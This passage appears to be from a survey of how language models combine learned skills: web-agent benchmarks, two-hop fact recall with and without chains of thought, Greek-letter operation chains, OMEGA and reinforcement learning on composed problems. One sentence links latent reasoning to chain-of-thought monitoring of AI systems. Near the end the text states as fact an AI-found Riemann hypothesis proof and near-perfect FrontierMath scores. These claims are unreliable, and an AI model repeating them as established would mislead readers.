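Furuta and colleagues measured some of these factors in CompWoB. The average success rate of five agents rose with the product of the success rates on the base tasks (a correlation of 0.69). It fell with the length of the instruction (−0.58) and with how deeply the page's elements were nested (−0.43). The total length of the page's code was more weakly correlated with success. These factors are probably correlated with each other, so we can't tell from these correlations which of them lower the success rate.

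A better control would keep all eight components on the page but ask the model to deal with only three. If the success rate stayed near the rate for three-component tasks, clutter would not be the main problem. Li, Liu and colleagues did not run this test, so their results show that the models have trouble with many familiar components at once, but not how much of that trouble comes from combining them.

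Their own method reduces the clutter on the page and the number of things the model has to do at once. The model splits the instruction into subgoals and the page into matching fragments. It then tries each subgoal on its own fragment in a simulated browser, with up to three attempts per fragment. Code generated by the model checks whether the actions worked. Successful attempts become examples in the prompt when the model works on the whole page.

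At eight components, this raised Qwen3-8B from 19% to 61% and GPT-4o-mini from 46% to 88%, close to the rates expected if errors on the components were independent. Li, Liu and colleagues infer that the models knew the parts but lacked the ability to combine them. The size of the gain supports this, but the checks and repeated attempts may also have made the models more reliable on the individual parts. The models also had help with the splitting, because the prompt listed the ten types of base task and gave the name of the current task. In the original CompWoB, a task's name consists of the names of its components. People had therefore supplied part of the decomposition, as with least-to-most prompting on SCAN.

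### Larger and newer models

The somewhat larger Qwen3-14B did better than Qwen3-8B on CompWoB+, but its success rate still fell by about a quarter between seven and eight components. With the decomposition method, it scored 78% at eight. Nobody seems to have published CompWoB+ results for leading models, or Skill-Mix results for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The steep declines in both tests are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do.

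The nearest evidence comes from WebArena, a more realistic test that simulates full websites such as an online shop. Li, Liu and colleagues list a score of 67.3% for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, on a checked version of the test. GPT-4o scored 23.5% on a selection of the original tasks. The gap is large enough to suggest real progress, even though the two scores come from different tasks and checking programs.

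Tasks that involve several services were harder for models of early 2026. *CompoWorld* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 completed 27.7% of the multi-service tasks in AutomationBench and Claude Opus 4.6 25.5%. Neither AutomationBench nor WebArena reports success by number of parts, so a low score may reflect difficult parts as much as difficulty in combining them.

*CompoWorld* also extends the idea of Zhao and colleagues' training experiment to agents. Its developers built 448 simulated services, such as email and calendars, and generated tasks in which information from one service is needed in another. After training on about 4,000 of these tasks, an open model with 35 billion weights rose from 10.3% to 32.3% on AutomationBench, ahead of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The average gain over eight benchmarks was smaller, at 9.2 points. The published comparison doesn't separate the benefit of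 practising combinations from that of practising with the services themselves. Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem in their experiment by training a control model on single skills.

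## Facts and operations learned separately, joined with and without written steps

A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them when it has to answer without writing out the steps. To answer "Where was the singer of 'Imagine' born?" directly, it must recall that John Lennon sang the song and that Lennon was born in Liverpool, but write only "Liverpool". This is a *two-hop question*, and Lennon is its *bridge entity*, the link between the two facts. With a chain of thought, the model can write Lennon's name first and then recall where he was born.

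Questions about real people make a poor test because the answer to the whole question may appear in a model's training data. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because the actress and the country often occur in the same documents. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented facts.

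### Where was Russ's spouse born?

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 couples. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts about every couple. The two facts were in separate documents, and each appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training data also contained a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", both with a direct answer and with written steps. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions about the other 243 couples.

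All four models did well with written steps but no better than chance without them, although they could answer questions about each fact separately. The two open models gave the correct city about the same probability as the answer to some other test question, so they showed no sign of partial success either. Practice with 450 other couples had not taught the models to join facts without written steps. Llama's accuracy with a chain of thought did depend on practice, and fell considerably when the training data contained no examples of one.

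The failure may occur because a Transformer processes a question in a fixed sequence of layers, so it must identify Hay before it reaches the layers that store Hay's birthplace. If that were the only obstacle, the model should still answer about half of the questions, because their facts would happen to be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones to ensure the right order, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also trained one of the middle layers to identify the bridge entity. The model learned to do this for the couples in its two-hop training questions, but not for the others.

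Llama did better than chance when both facts were in the same training document. This is weaker evidence that it combined the facts, since it could have learned a direct link between Russ and Showing. Its accuracy fell when facts about three other couples were placed between the two relevant facts, and dropped to chance with facts about ten couples.

It also did better than chance without fine-tuning when the facts were in the prompt, but even this is hard for some models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three birth years, adds three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and asks for a birth year that can be found only by combining both kinds of information. Guessing would score 33.3%. Only Transformers with 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when the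 prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

### One invented fact and one real one

The results changed when only one of the facts was invented. Llama learned from fine-tuning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and it had already learned from pretraining who created Scala. Balesni and colleagues built 17 small sets of such facts. Llama got more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones right, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. It therefore joined the facts in at most about a third of the cases where it got both right.

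That success rate is low but well above chance, and neither memory nor a shortcut can explain it, because nobody had written about Nadia's favourite language before. Llama can therefore sometimes join two separately learned facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues were interested in this because people who monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought depend on the systems writing their reasoning down.

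They also gave 19 general models two-hop questions about real people and things, counting only questions where the model knew both facts. The models did better with written steps than without, though the gap may be smaller for larger models. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so it is unclear how large the gap is in current models.

### Why the second fact matters more

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact makes such a difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible answer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small Transformer from scratch on artificial facts. Every fact appeared by itself in the training data, but only some, labelled "practised" in the table, also appeared in two-hop questions.

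| First fact | Second fact | New two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | solved |
| not practised | practised | improved late in training |
| practised | not practised | failed |
| not practised | not practised | failed |

The outcome therefore depended on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the early and late layers do. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the early layers find the answer and the late layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the early layers find the bridge entity, and the late layers must then look up a fact about it. The late layers learn to do this only for facts that have been the second hop in a training question.

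Two experiments support this account. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of a bridge entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. Late in training, the model still answered correctly even when the replacement came from an unpractised fact, so the early layers were producing a usable representation of the entity. They then trained only the late layers on the unpractised facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although this extra training included no two-hop questions.

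The pattern resembles the "jump" split of SCAN, where models couldn't use a word in longer commands if they had only seen it by itself. It also fits the results for Llama. None of the facts about the 243 test couples had been part of a two-hop question, so they belong in the last row of the table. A real fact, such as who created Scala, may well have been the second hop of some sentence in the pretraining data, which would put it in the second row. Nobody has checked Llama's pretraining data for this.

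A network can also use the same layers twice. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, the network could solve all four kinds of question. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used a stricter test, in which the bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training question, and a looped network of this general type answered almost no questions correctly. Networks that turn the bridge entity back into a token embedding before the second pass did better. Two of three versions were almost perfect when trained only to predict the answers. When these versions were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose at first and then declined.

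Writing a chain of thought has a similar effect without changing the network. Once the model has written "Hay", it reads the name as input, and the remaining question, where Hay was born, is one it has practised.

### A bound on the error of the whole chain

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a theorem about why this helps with chains of any length. Suppose a task takes T steps. At each step, the same model reads the text so far and writes the next k tokens. It has never trained on the whole task, only on the individual steps. Let Rᵢ be its average loss on step i when everything before that step is correct. The loss is a measure of error that grows as the model gives the right tokens less probability. Then

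R(whole task) ≤ c × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),  c = B × k / log 2,

where B is the largest possible loss on one token. In words, the error on the unseen whole is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the familiar steps. The constant does not depend on the number of steps.

The proof bounds the probability of the first mistake in a chain. Until that mistake, the model has written only correct text, so the next step is of a familiar kind. If the model writes a wrong token, it gave the right one a probability of at most one half. Its loss is then at least log 2 on that token and at least (log 2)/k on the step as a whole, so the probability of a mistake at step i is at most Rᵢ × k / log 2. Adding these probabilities and multiplying by the largest possible loss gives the bound.

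The same reasoning is simpler in terms of accuracy. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in nine steps is no more than 9 × 1% = 9%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct chain is

0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914,

or about 91%. Errors add up, but they do not make the whole task far harder than its steps.

The theorem itself gives a much looser numerical guarantee. If each step has ten tokens and the loss treats any probability below 1% as 1%, then B is about 4.6 and c is about 66. With an average loss of 0.01 per step, the bound for nine steps is about 6. This is higher than the largest possible loss, so the bound rules nothing out. The theorem is more useful for identifying what the total error depends on.

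Liang and colleagues also show that the part of the error due to limited training data grows only with √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples for each step. All the steps train the same model, so four times as many steps double this part of the error.

The theorem assumes that each step of the test chain comes from the same distribution as the training examples for that step, and that the text before each step contains all the information required for that step. If the training and test distributions differ, the bound gets an extra term for each step, which can be large. The theory covers only supervised training, not reinforcement learning on composed functions.

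### Five operations on Greek letters

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs (α with β, γ with δ, ε with ω), doubling each letter, removing repeated neighbours, and moving the first letter to the end. For example, applying double, reverse and swap in order turns αγ into ααγγ, then γγαα, then δδββ.

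1. Doubling gives ααγγ. The operations left are reverse and swap.
2. Reversing gives γγαα. The operation left is swap.
3. Swapping gives δδββ, the final answer.

At each step, the model writes the new string and the remaining operations. In the comparison without written steps, it has to give δδββ immediately. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on single operations, on chains of three, or on a mixture of chains of three and five. Each training set contained about 5,000 operations in total. The table shows accuracy on 500 new chains of each length.

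| Training data | Written steps? | 3 operations | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Chains of 3 | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Single operations | no | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Chains of 3 | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | no | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

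In the table, written steps raise accuracy on nine operations from 5.7% to 90.4%, with the same model and the same amount of practice. An accuracy of 90.4% on nine operations corresponds to about 98.9% per step, close to the example above.

The top row is less encouraging, though it comes closest to the theorem's setting, in which a model learns only single steps. Its score on three operations implies about 97% accuracy per step, which would give 77% on nine operations if the steps stayed equally hard. The actual score was 22.3%, or about 85% per step, probably because the steps of a long chain were unfamiliar. A model trained only on single operations has never seen a list of nine or had to continue after finishing the first. If so, the steps were out-of-distribution, and the theorem in its basic form does not apply. Training on chains of three largely solved this problem, even though the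 test chains were up to three times as long.

In another experiment, similar to SCAN's "jump" split, Liang and colleagues kept one operation out of all the training chains and showed it only by itself. With written steps, the models scored between 66.7% (when the operation was doubling) and 87.1% (reversing) on chains of nine operations. Some of the test chains may not have contained the withheld operation. If the chains use all five operations equally often, about 13% of those with nine operations would lack it, and the model that had never seen doubling in a chain must still have solved at least 61% of the rest. Without written steps, the models for four of the withheld operations scored between 1.5% and 9.7%.

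### Keeping track of the current state

Liang and colleagues also tested the assumption about what the written text must contain. They again used the models with one withheld operation, but removed the input string and the list of remaining operations from each written step. The table gives the average over the five withheld operations.

| Operations in the test chain | Full state written out | Without it |
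|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 89.3% |
| 7 | 85.4% | 67.6% |

The difference is small for short chains and substantial for seven operations, though results without the full state varied widely between training runs. Liang and colleagues take this as support for the assumption. But the prompt still contained the full list of operations, so the model had lost no information and only had to work out how far along the list it was. The experiment shows that an explicit record helps a model track its position in the list. It does not test what happens when the text lacks something the next step needs.

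Written steps made a similar difference on school mathematics problems. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA and tested them on GSM8K. Llama 2 7B scored 39.1% after training with written solutions and 8.2% after training on answers alone. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores were 79.2% and 19.4%. MetaMathQA and GSM8K are closely related, so these results provide little evidence about new combinations.

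### A mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a far more pessimistic conclusion with a similar design. They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Asked to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, a model should first write NCCY and the remaining operation, F2, which include everything it needs for the last step. It should then write the answer, CCYN.

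The two operations, F1 and F2, can be paired in four ways. Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the pairs and tested them on the fourth. The models were 100% correct on familiar pairs. When the withheld pair was F1 followed by F1, the models got the intermediate step right every time but the final answer in only 0.01% of cases. The results were the same when the withheld pair was F2 followed by F2.

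The training data may explain this result. If F1–F1 is missing, every training chain that starts with F1 ends with F2. A model can therefore learn to apply F2 after an initial F1, regardless of which second operation is specified. This shortcut always works in training but fails on every test item except a few strings for which both operations give the same result. Zhao and colleagues report that the models did treat F1–F1 as F1–F2. As with the modified subjects in COGS, the training data fit two rules, and the models learned the one the designers did not intend.

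When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing pair amounting to about 0.015% of the data, the models quickly learned to handle it. This suggests that the models had little left to learn about the operations themselves.

In another case in the study, the models gave the right answers but wrote the wrong steps. Models trained only on F1–F2 got every answer right for F2–F1, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. But they wrote the intermediate string for F1–F2, so checking only their final answers would have missed their failure to follow the instruction.

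Pretraining did not help much. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models on the same kind of data, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% on the withheld pair and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on chains of two operations, neither model could reliably handle chains of three, or even a single operation. By contrast, Liang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B generalized from chains of three operations to chains of nine with 79.3% accuracy.

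These results are consistent with Liang and colleagues' theorem. In the mirage study, the training data never included the last step of the withheld pair after that prompt, and the models got it wrong almost every time. The sum of the step errors was therefore large, so the bound allows the large overall error. The studies do conflict if one reads them more broadly. The mirage study shows that a model that has learned both operations and writes out its steps can still fail to combine them. Atom-Task shows that this failure is not a general limit of chain-of-thought reasoning.

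The most plausible reason for the difference is the variety of the training chains. Atom-Task has 125 possible chains of three operations drawn from five, while the mirage study had three pairs, so a shortcut based on which operation follows which would rarely work in Atom-Task. The mirage study also didn't train on single operations, but this is a less likely explanation because the Qwen3-4B trained only on chains of three had no separate practice with single operations either.

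A theorem by Zhao and colleagues bounds the error on test data by the training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the two distributions. When the training and test data share no combinations, this difference is at its maximum and the bound allows any amount of error. The theorem therefore can't explain why some models succeed on new combinations while others fail.

Small size and training from scratch can't fully explain the failures either, because the larger, pretrained LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B also did badly on the withheld pair. Isolating the effect of variety would require repeating the mirage experiment with the same models and more operations, still withholding some pairs.

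## Mathematical skills trained singly and tested together: OMEGA

In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues trained models on mathematical skills one at a time, then tested them on problems that need two at once. The skills, such as finding a highest common factor or counting the regions of a figure, are richer than the letter-string tasks of Atom-Task and the mirage study. The models improved much on the separate skills but hardly at all on most of the joint problems. A few months later, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model does learn to combine skills if its training rewards it for doing so.

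### Harder problems, joint problems and new approaches

OMEGA's training problems come from 40 program-written templates in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. Sun and colleagues use them to test three kinds of generalization, which they adapt from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity.

*Exploratory* problems are harder versions of a kind the model has trained on. For example, a model might train on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, then be tested on a regular 12-sided polygon.

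The method practised in training fails on *transformative* problems. In one training problem, a model counts the five-letter words it can form from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do case by case. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Here it is easier to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter throughout, since only those need more copies than are available. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

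*Compositional* problems join two trained skills. In one pair, the model practises finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of

f(x) = x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and g(x) = x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

1. For whole numbers such as 21385 and 2961, repeated division works: 21385 = 7 × 2961 + 658, then 2961 = 4 × 658 + 329, then 658 = 2 × 329. The highest common factor is 329.
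2. Finding the roots of a polynomial teaches a model to split it into factors. Here f(x) = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and g(x) = (x² + 1)(x² − 4).
3. The shared factor is x² + 1, which is the answer.

Neither skill is enough in the form the model practised. The training problem asks for real roots, but x² + 1 has none. The only real root of f is 1, and those of g are 2 and −2, so a model that only compared real roots would conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. It has to treat factors of polynomials as it treats factors of numbers. Sun and colleagues wanted problems that require integrating skills in this way, and avoided those that can be solved by applying one skill and then the other.

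A problem's category depends on what the model was trained on. OMEGA also uses the problem about rectangles in the 12-sided polygon as a joint problem for a model trained on rotated polygons and on patterns in random words.

### What improved and what did not

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Each experiment used 1,000 training problems from the two lowest of five difficulty levels. In the experiments that tested two skills together, 500 of the training problems came from each skill and none required both.

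Accuracy improved most on exploratory problems. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, it rose from 30% to 91% at the trained difficulty and reached 83% one level higher. In geometry, it rose 31 percentage points at the trained difficulty and 8 points above it. But accuracy on highest-common-factor problems at the top level stayed at 3%, even when training covered the four levels below.

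Training also improved the separate skills in the joint tests, though unevenly. Accuracy rose from 13% to 69% on rotated polygons, but only from 6% to 16% on word patterns. Most of the joint tests gained less than 6 points. For the two that gained more, Sun and colleagues repeated the training with other skills:

| Joint test | Skills trained separately | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count matrices of rank 3 | matrix rank, letter probabilities | 30% | 38% |
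| | matrix rank, word patterns | 30% | 35% |
| | highest common factor, letter probabilities | 30% | 29% |
| | highest common factor, linear equations | 30% | 12% |
| Count rectangles in a polygon | rotated polygons, word patterns | 5% | 20% |
| | rotated polygons, sharing out letters | 5% | 10% |
| | other geometry, word patterns | 5% | 7% |
| | highest common factor, linear equations | 5% | 2% |

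OMEGA infers that reinforcement learning helps only when the two skills are closely related to each other and to the test. The matrix results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model got better at matrix rank and this alone raised its score. The joint tests are too small to show which explanation is right. Each had only 20 to 50 items, so the rise from 30% to 38% amounts to about four items at most.

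On transformative problems, accuracy after training was often 0%. One such problem asked for the rank of a chequerboard matrix of ones and zeros, which is 2 at any size because the matrix has only two different rows. Accuracy on this problem fell from 70% to 40% after training, while accuracy on ordinary rank problems rose by 56 points.

The joint tests probably don't always consist only of familiar parts. In the matrix test, a solver must count how many of 512 matrices have rank 3, where three of the entries can each be any whole number from 3 to 10. This requires checking every matrix or deriving a formula for when the rank drops. Finding the rank of one given matrix and computing letter probabilities don't give practice in either. A model may therefore fail because it wasn't trained on a skill the test requires.

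### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by inventing the parts. They used 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them names that don't reveal what they do. For example, func_16 removes neighbouring repeats and func_15 puts angle marks around each character. In func_15(func_16("aab")), the inner function returns "ab" and the outer one turns it into «a»«b». In the opposite order, the result is «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's.

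Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all 25 functions individually. The model wrote solutions with access to the functions' definitions, and the researchers then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. In a second stage, they split the functions into two groups, trained the model on one and tested it on nested functions from the other.

The researchers compared three kinds of second-stage training. Two used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. In the third, which was supervised, the model repeatedly wrote answers and then learned to imitate the correct ones.

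| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Supervised training on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. After training on single functions, the model was about 90% accurate on them, so its failure on nested functions can't be due to not having learned the individual ones.

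The skill of composing functions was still far from complete. If errors were independent, a score of 64% on two functions would imply 80% on each one, and therefore 51% on three and 41% on four. The actual score was about half the predicted one for three functions and little more than a third of it for four. Some of the shortfall may come from the intermediate strings, which can be longer and stranger than the training inputs.

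An analysis of the wrong answers supports that explanation. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to three-function problems. The model trained with reinforcement learning on pairs never ignored the nesting, and its most common failure was a mistake inside a single function. The other models mostly ignored the nesting or misread it.

Yuan and colleagues also asked whether training had only made the model more likely to choose answers it could already produce, as seems to have happened when Fu and Liu trained models on SCAN's length split. On problems with five nested functions, the model scored 4 points higher after training than before when allowed one attempt, and about 25 points higher when allowed 1,024. This widening gap is good evidence that the model had learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

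Some of the benefit carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Among models that had learned the basics of Countdown, accuracy with three numbers was about 17% without reinforcement learning, 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and 35% when that training included pairs. With four numbers, the best model reached about 6%. A model that had practised string pairs but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

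### What separates the two results

The results agree where the designs are most similar. Training on single functions, the closest equivalent of OMEGA's training on single skills, also led to almost no success on problems combining three functions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training only on single skills explains OMEGA's result. Under Fu and Liu's definition, such training supplies the parts but no example of the rule that joins them. Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included nested function calls, but that was not enough to make the model use the rule here.

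The form of the reward is a less likely explanation, since both studies rewarded correct final answers. OMEGA's training had no problems where combining two skills could earn a reward. But the training method did matter within Yuan and colleagues' study, where supervised training on pairs fell far behind.

The parts also combine differently in the two studies. String functions all combine in the same way, with one passing its output to the next. In OMEGA, combining common factors with polynomial roots requires a different idea from combining polygons with word patterns. Practice on one OMEGA pair might therefore help little with another, though neither study tested this. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues, who include several of OMEGA's creators, report solid gains on recomposed skills in programming but persistent weakness where a problem requires a new approach.

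The later paper *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single-step problems with training on composed ones, keeping everything else the same. The problems involved operations on data structures such as lists and trees. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. In models from three families, training on single steps gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on composed problems improved performance on these sequences and largely preserved or improved performance on single steps.

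The contrast was greatest when a problem split into branches whose results had to be merged. Such problems resemble OMEGA's joint problems more closely than simple chains do. Models trained on single steps were nearly perfect on those steps, but their accuracy quickly fell to almost zero on whole problems. Training on composed problems helped considerably, though accuracy still dropped steeply as the problems grew.

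He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound:

P(failure on the composed task) ≤ C × ε,

where ε is the error rate on single-step training problems. To find C, take each situation that can arise during a composed task, divide its expected number of occurrences by its share of the single-step training data, and choose the largest result. If training covers the situations in the right proportions, C is the number of steps and the errors simply add up, much as in Liang and colleagues' theorem. But suppose some situation arises in half of the composed tasks and makes up only 0.1% of the training data. Then C is at least 500, and with an error rate of 1% the bound guarantees nothing. In the other direction, if a wrong first step always spoils the final answer, a model that does well on composed tasks must also do well on their first steps.

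### Must a model see combinations before reinforcement learning?

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result they describe as in tension with the one for string functions. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic with remainders, with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. Composed problems chained several calculations, each using the previous answer. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations helped substantially if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples it did not help, although the model had learned the separate calculations.

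The studies may disagree because they began reinforcement learning with problems that combined different numbers of parts. In this type of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their starting model could often solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with combinations of at least three parts. If their model almost never solved these, it had few successes to learn from. Starting their model on pairs would test this explanation.

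Even when training succeeds, the arrangement of the parts can affect how hard a problem is. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could build expressions of unfamiliar shapes. The models learned shapes that split the calculation evenly before they learned deeply nested ones, and some nested shapes remained difficult.

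### Chaining ordinary mathematics problems

Developers can produce composed training problems from ordinary ones. *Composition-RL*, by Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), describes a method that makes one problem depend on the answer to another. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 2 and 5, so the answer is 7. The second problem is to simplify an algebraic expression that contains the number 1. The method replaces this 1 with Y, calls the first answer X and adds the condition that Y = X − 6. The model must then solve the first problem to find the value of Y in the second.

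With the number of training problems held equal, training on composed pairs raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 23.3% to 27.3%. A larger set of pairs raised it to 30.5%, and a curriculum of single problems, then pairs, then chains of three raised it to 37.9%. Training on combinations therefore helped with real mathematics, but AIME problems are not withheld combinations, so the gains may also come from harder or more plentiful training problems.

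Training on single problems can help a model solve chained ones. Xu and colleagues compared a small model with a version given further reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. The further-trained version scored 2.3 points higher on single problems and 6.6 points higher on chained ones. The chained problems require applying one skill after another, and OMEGA's designers tried to avoid problems of that kind.

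### Hard mathematics in late 2026

The models that Sun and colleagues tested without further training, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, date from early 2025. Their accuracy fell to near zero on OMEGA's most complex problems, but leading models have since become far stronger. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November 2026.

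A proof of an open problem is new as a whole, so a model can't have recalled it, but it is harder to judge how much the model had to recombine known ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The outside experts who reviewed it, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which it rests. Some of the ideas in such a proof may already appear together in earlier papers, while the model may have been the first to connect others.

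Without the training data, nobody outside the laboratories can tell which combinations are new to a model and which it has trained on. Training on composed problems makes this harder. Xu and colleagues started from 12,000 problems, which can form almost 144 million ordered pairs, and a developer can train on any selection of them. A high score on a mathematics benchmark also doesn't measure success on individual skills separately from success in combining them.

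## Whether an unseen combination is out-of-distribution for a web-trained model

Full access to a model's training data would show which combinations the model has seen, but not whether the unseen ones are out-of-distribution. Some researchers think web text already covers the classic tests. Others point out that no corpus can contain every combination. The answer may depend on how abstractly one describes the data.

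### Has the web already covered SCAN and COGS?

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* that tests such as SCAN and COGS are a poor fit for pretrained models. The tests rely on a controlled split between training and test data, which suits networks trained from scratch, and many use simple English that is probably already represented in pretraining data. Dhar and colleagues make this argument in their introduction and don't report searching any corpus. Overlap with pretraining data is easy to believe for COGS, since "The cake on the table burned" is ordinary English, but less obvious for SCAN, because hardly anyone writes "jump opposite left twice after walk around right" except when discussing SCAN.

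In *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues (2024) selected kitchen video clips for training that show people cutting various foods and handling celery, but never cutting celery. "Cut celery" is therefore a new combination for a model trained only on these clips. The researchers also tested LLaMA 2, whose training data almost certainly included recipes with chopped celery. They warn that pretraining may expose models to the held-out combinations in this way.

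But a familiar sentence doesn't make the whole task familiar. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe a dataset by the distribution

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x),

where x is an input and y is its correct output. In a *covariate shift*, only p(x) changes, so the inputs differ but the same input would still have the same answer. The COGS test is an example. In a *label shift*, only p(y | x) changes. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. In a *full shift*, both change.

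Web text may contain "jump twice" many times, but the phrase is rarely followed by JUMP JUMP. So even if Dhar and colleagues are right about the English inputs, pretraining may cover only those inputs, and the model still has to learn to map them to actions or logical forms. A copy of the benchmark would contain both inputs and outputs, and SCAN's commands and answers have been public since 2018. Fu and Liu's supervised models still failed most of SCAN's length split, despite any such exposure.

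### Which data differ from which?

A shift can arise between any two stages of a model's development, as three kinds of test from earlier sections illustrate:

| Test | Difference the designer controls | Difference left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch on SCAN | training and test | none |
| T5 fine-tuned on COGS | fine-tuning and test | pretraining and test |
| GPT-3 prompted with SCAN examples | prompt and test | pretraining and test |

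"Out-of-distribution" describes the first test precisely but needs qualification in the other two. "The cake on the table burned" is out-of-distribution relative to T5's fine-tuning data, but probably not relative to its pretraining data.

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers on generalization in language processing. In many of them, the researchers assumed without checking that the test data differed from the training data, which Hupkes and colleagues call an *assumed shift*. Assumed shifts were most common when researchers tested a pretrained model directly, and their share grew in the years before 2022. Hupkes and colleagues attribute this to the use of ever larger training corpora.

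Some researchers compare tests of unseen combinations to experiments with adults, who also bring a lifetime of language that the experimenter didn't control. Psychologists can be almost certain that a participant has never met a particular invented word. Researchers have a harder time being sure of this for a model, although they can sometimes search its training data, which they can't do with a person.

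Another way to avoid the problem is to skip web pretraining. Zhao and colleagues trained their models from scratch for this reason. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also notes how hard it is to define truly out-of-distribution data for heavily pretrained models. It therefore starts with a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and tests it on stories with typos, which the originals should hardly contain. This makes the out-of-distribution label reliable, but the results come from a small model trained on very narrow data.

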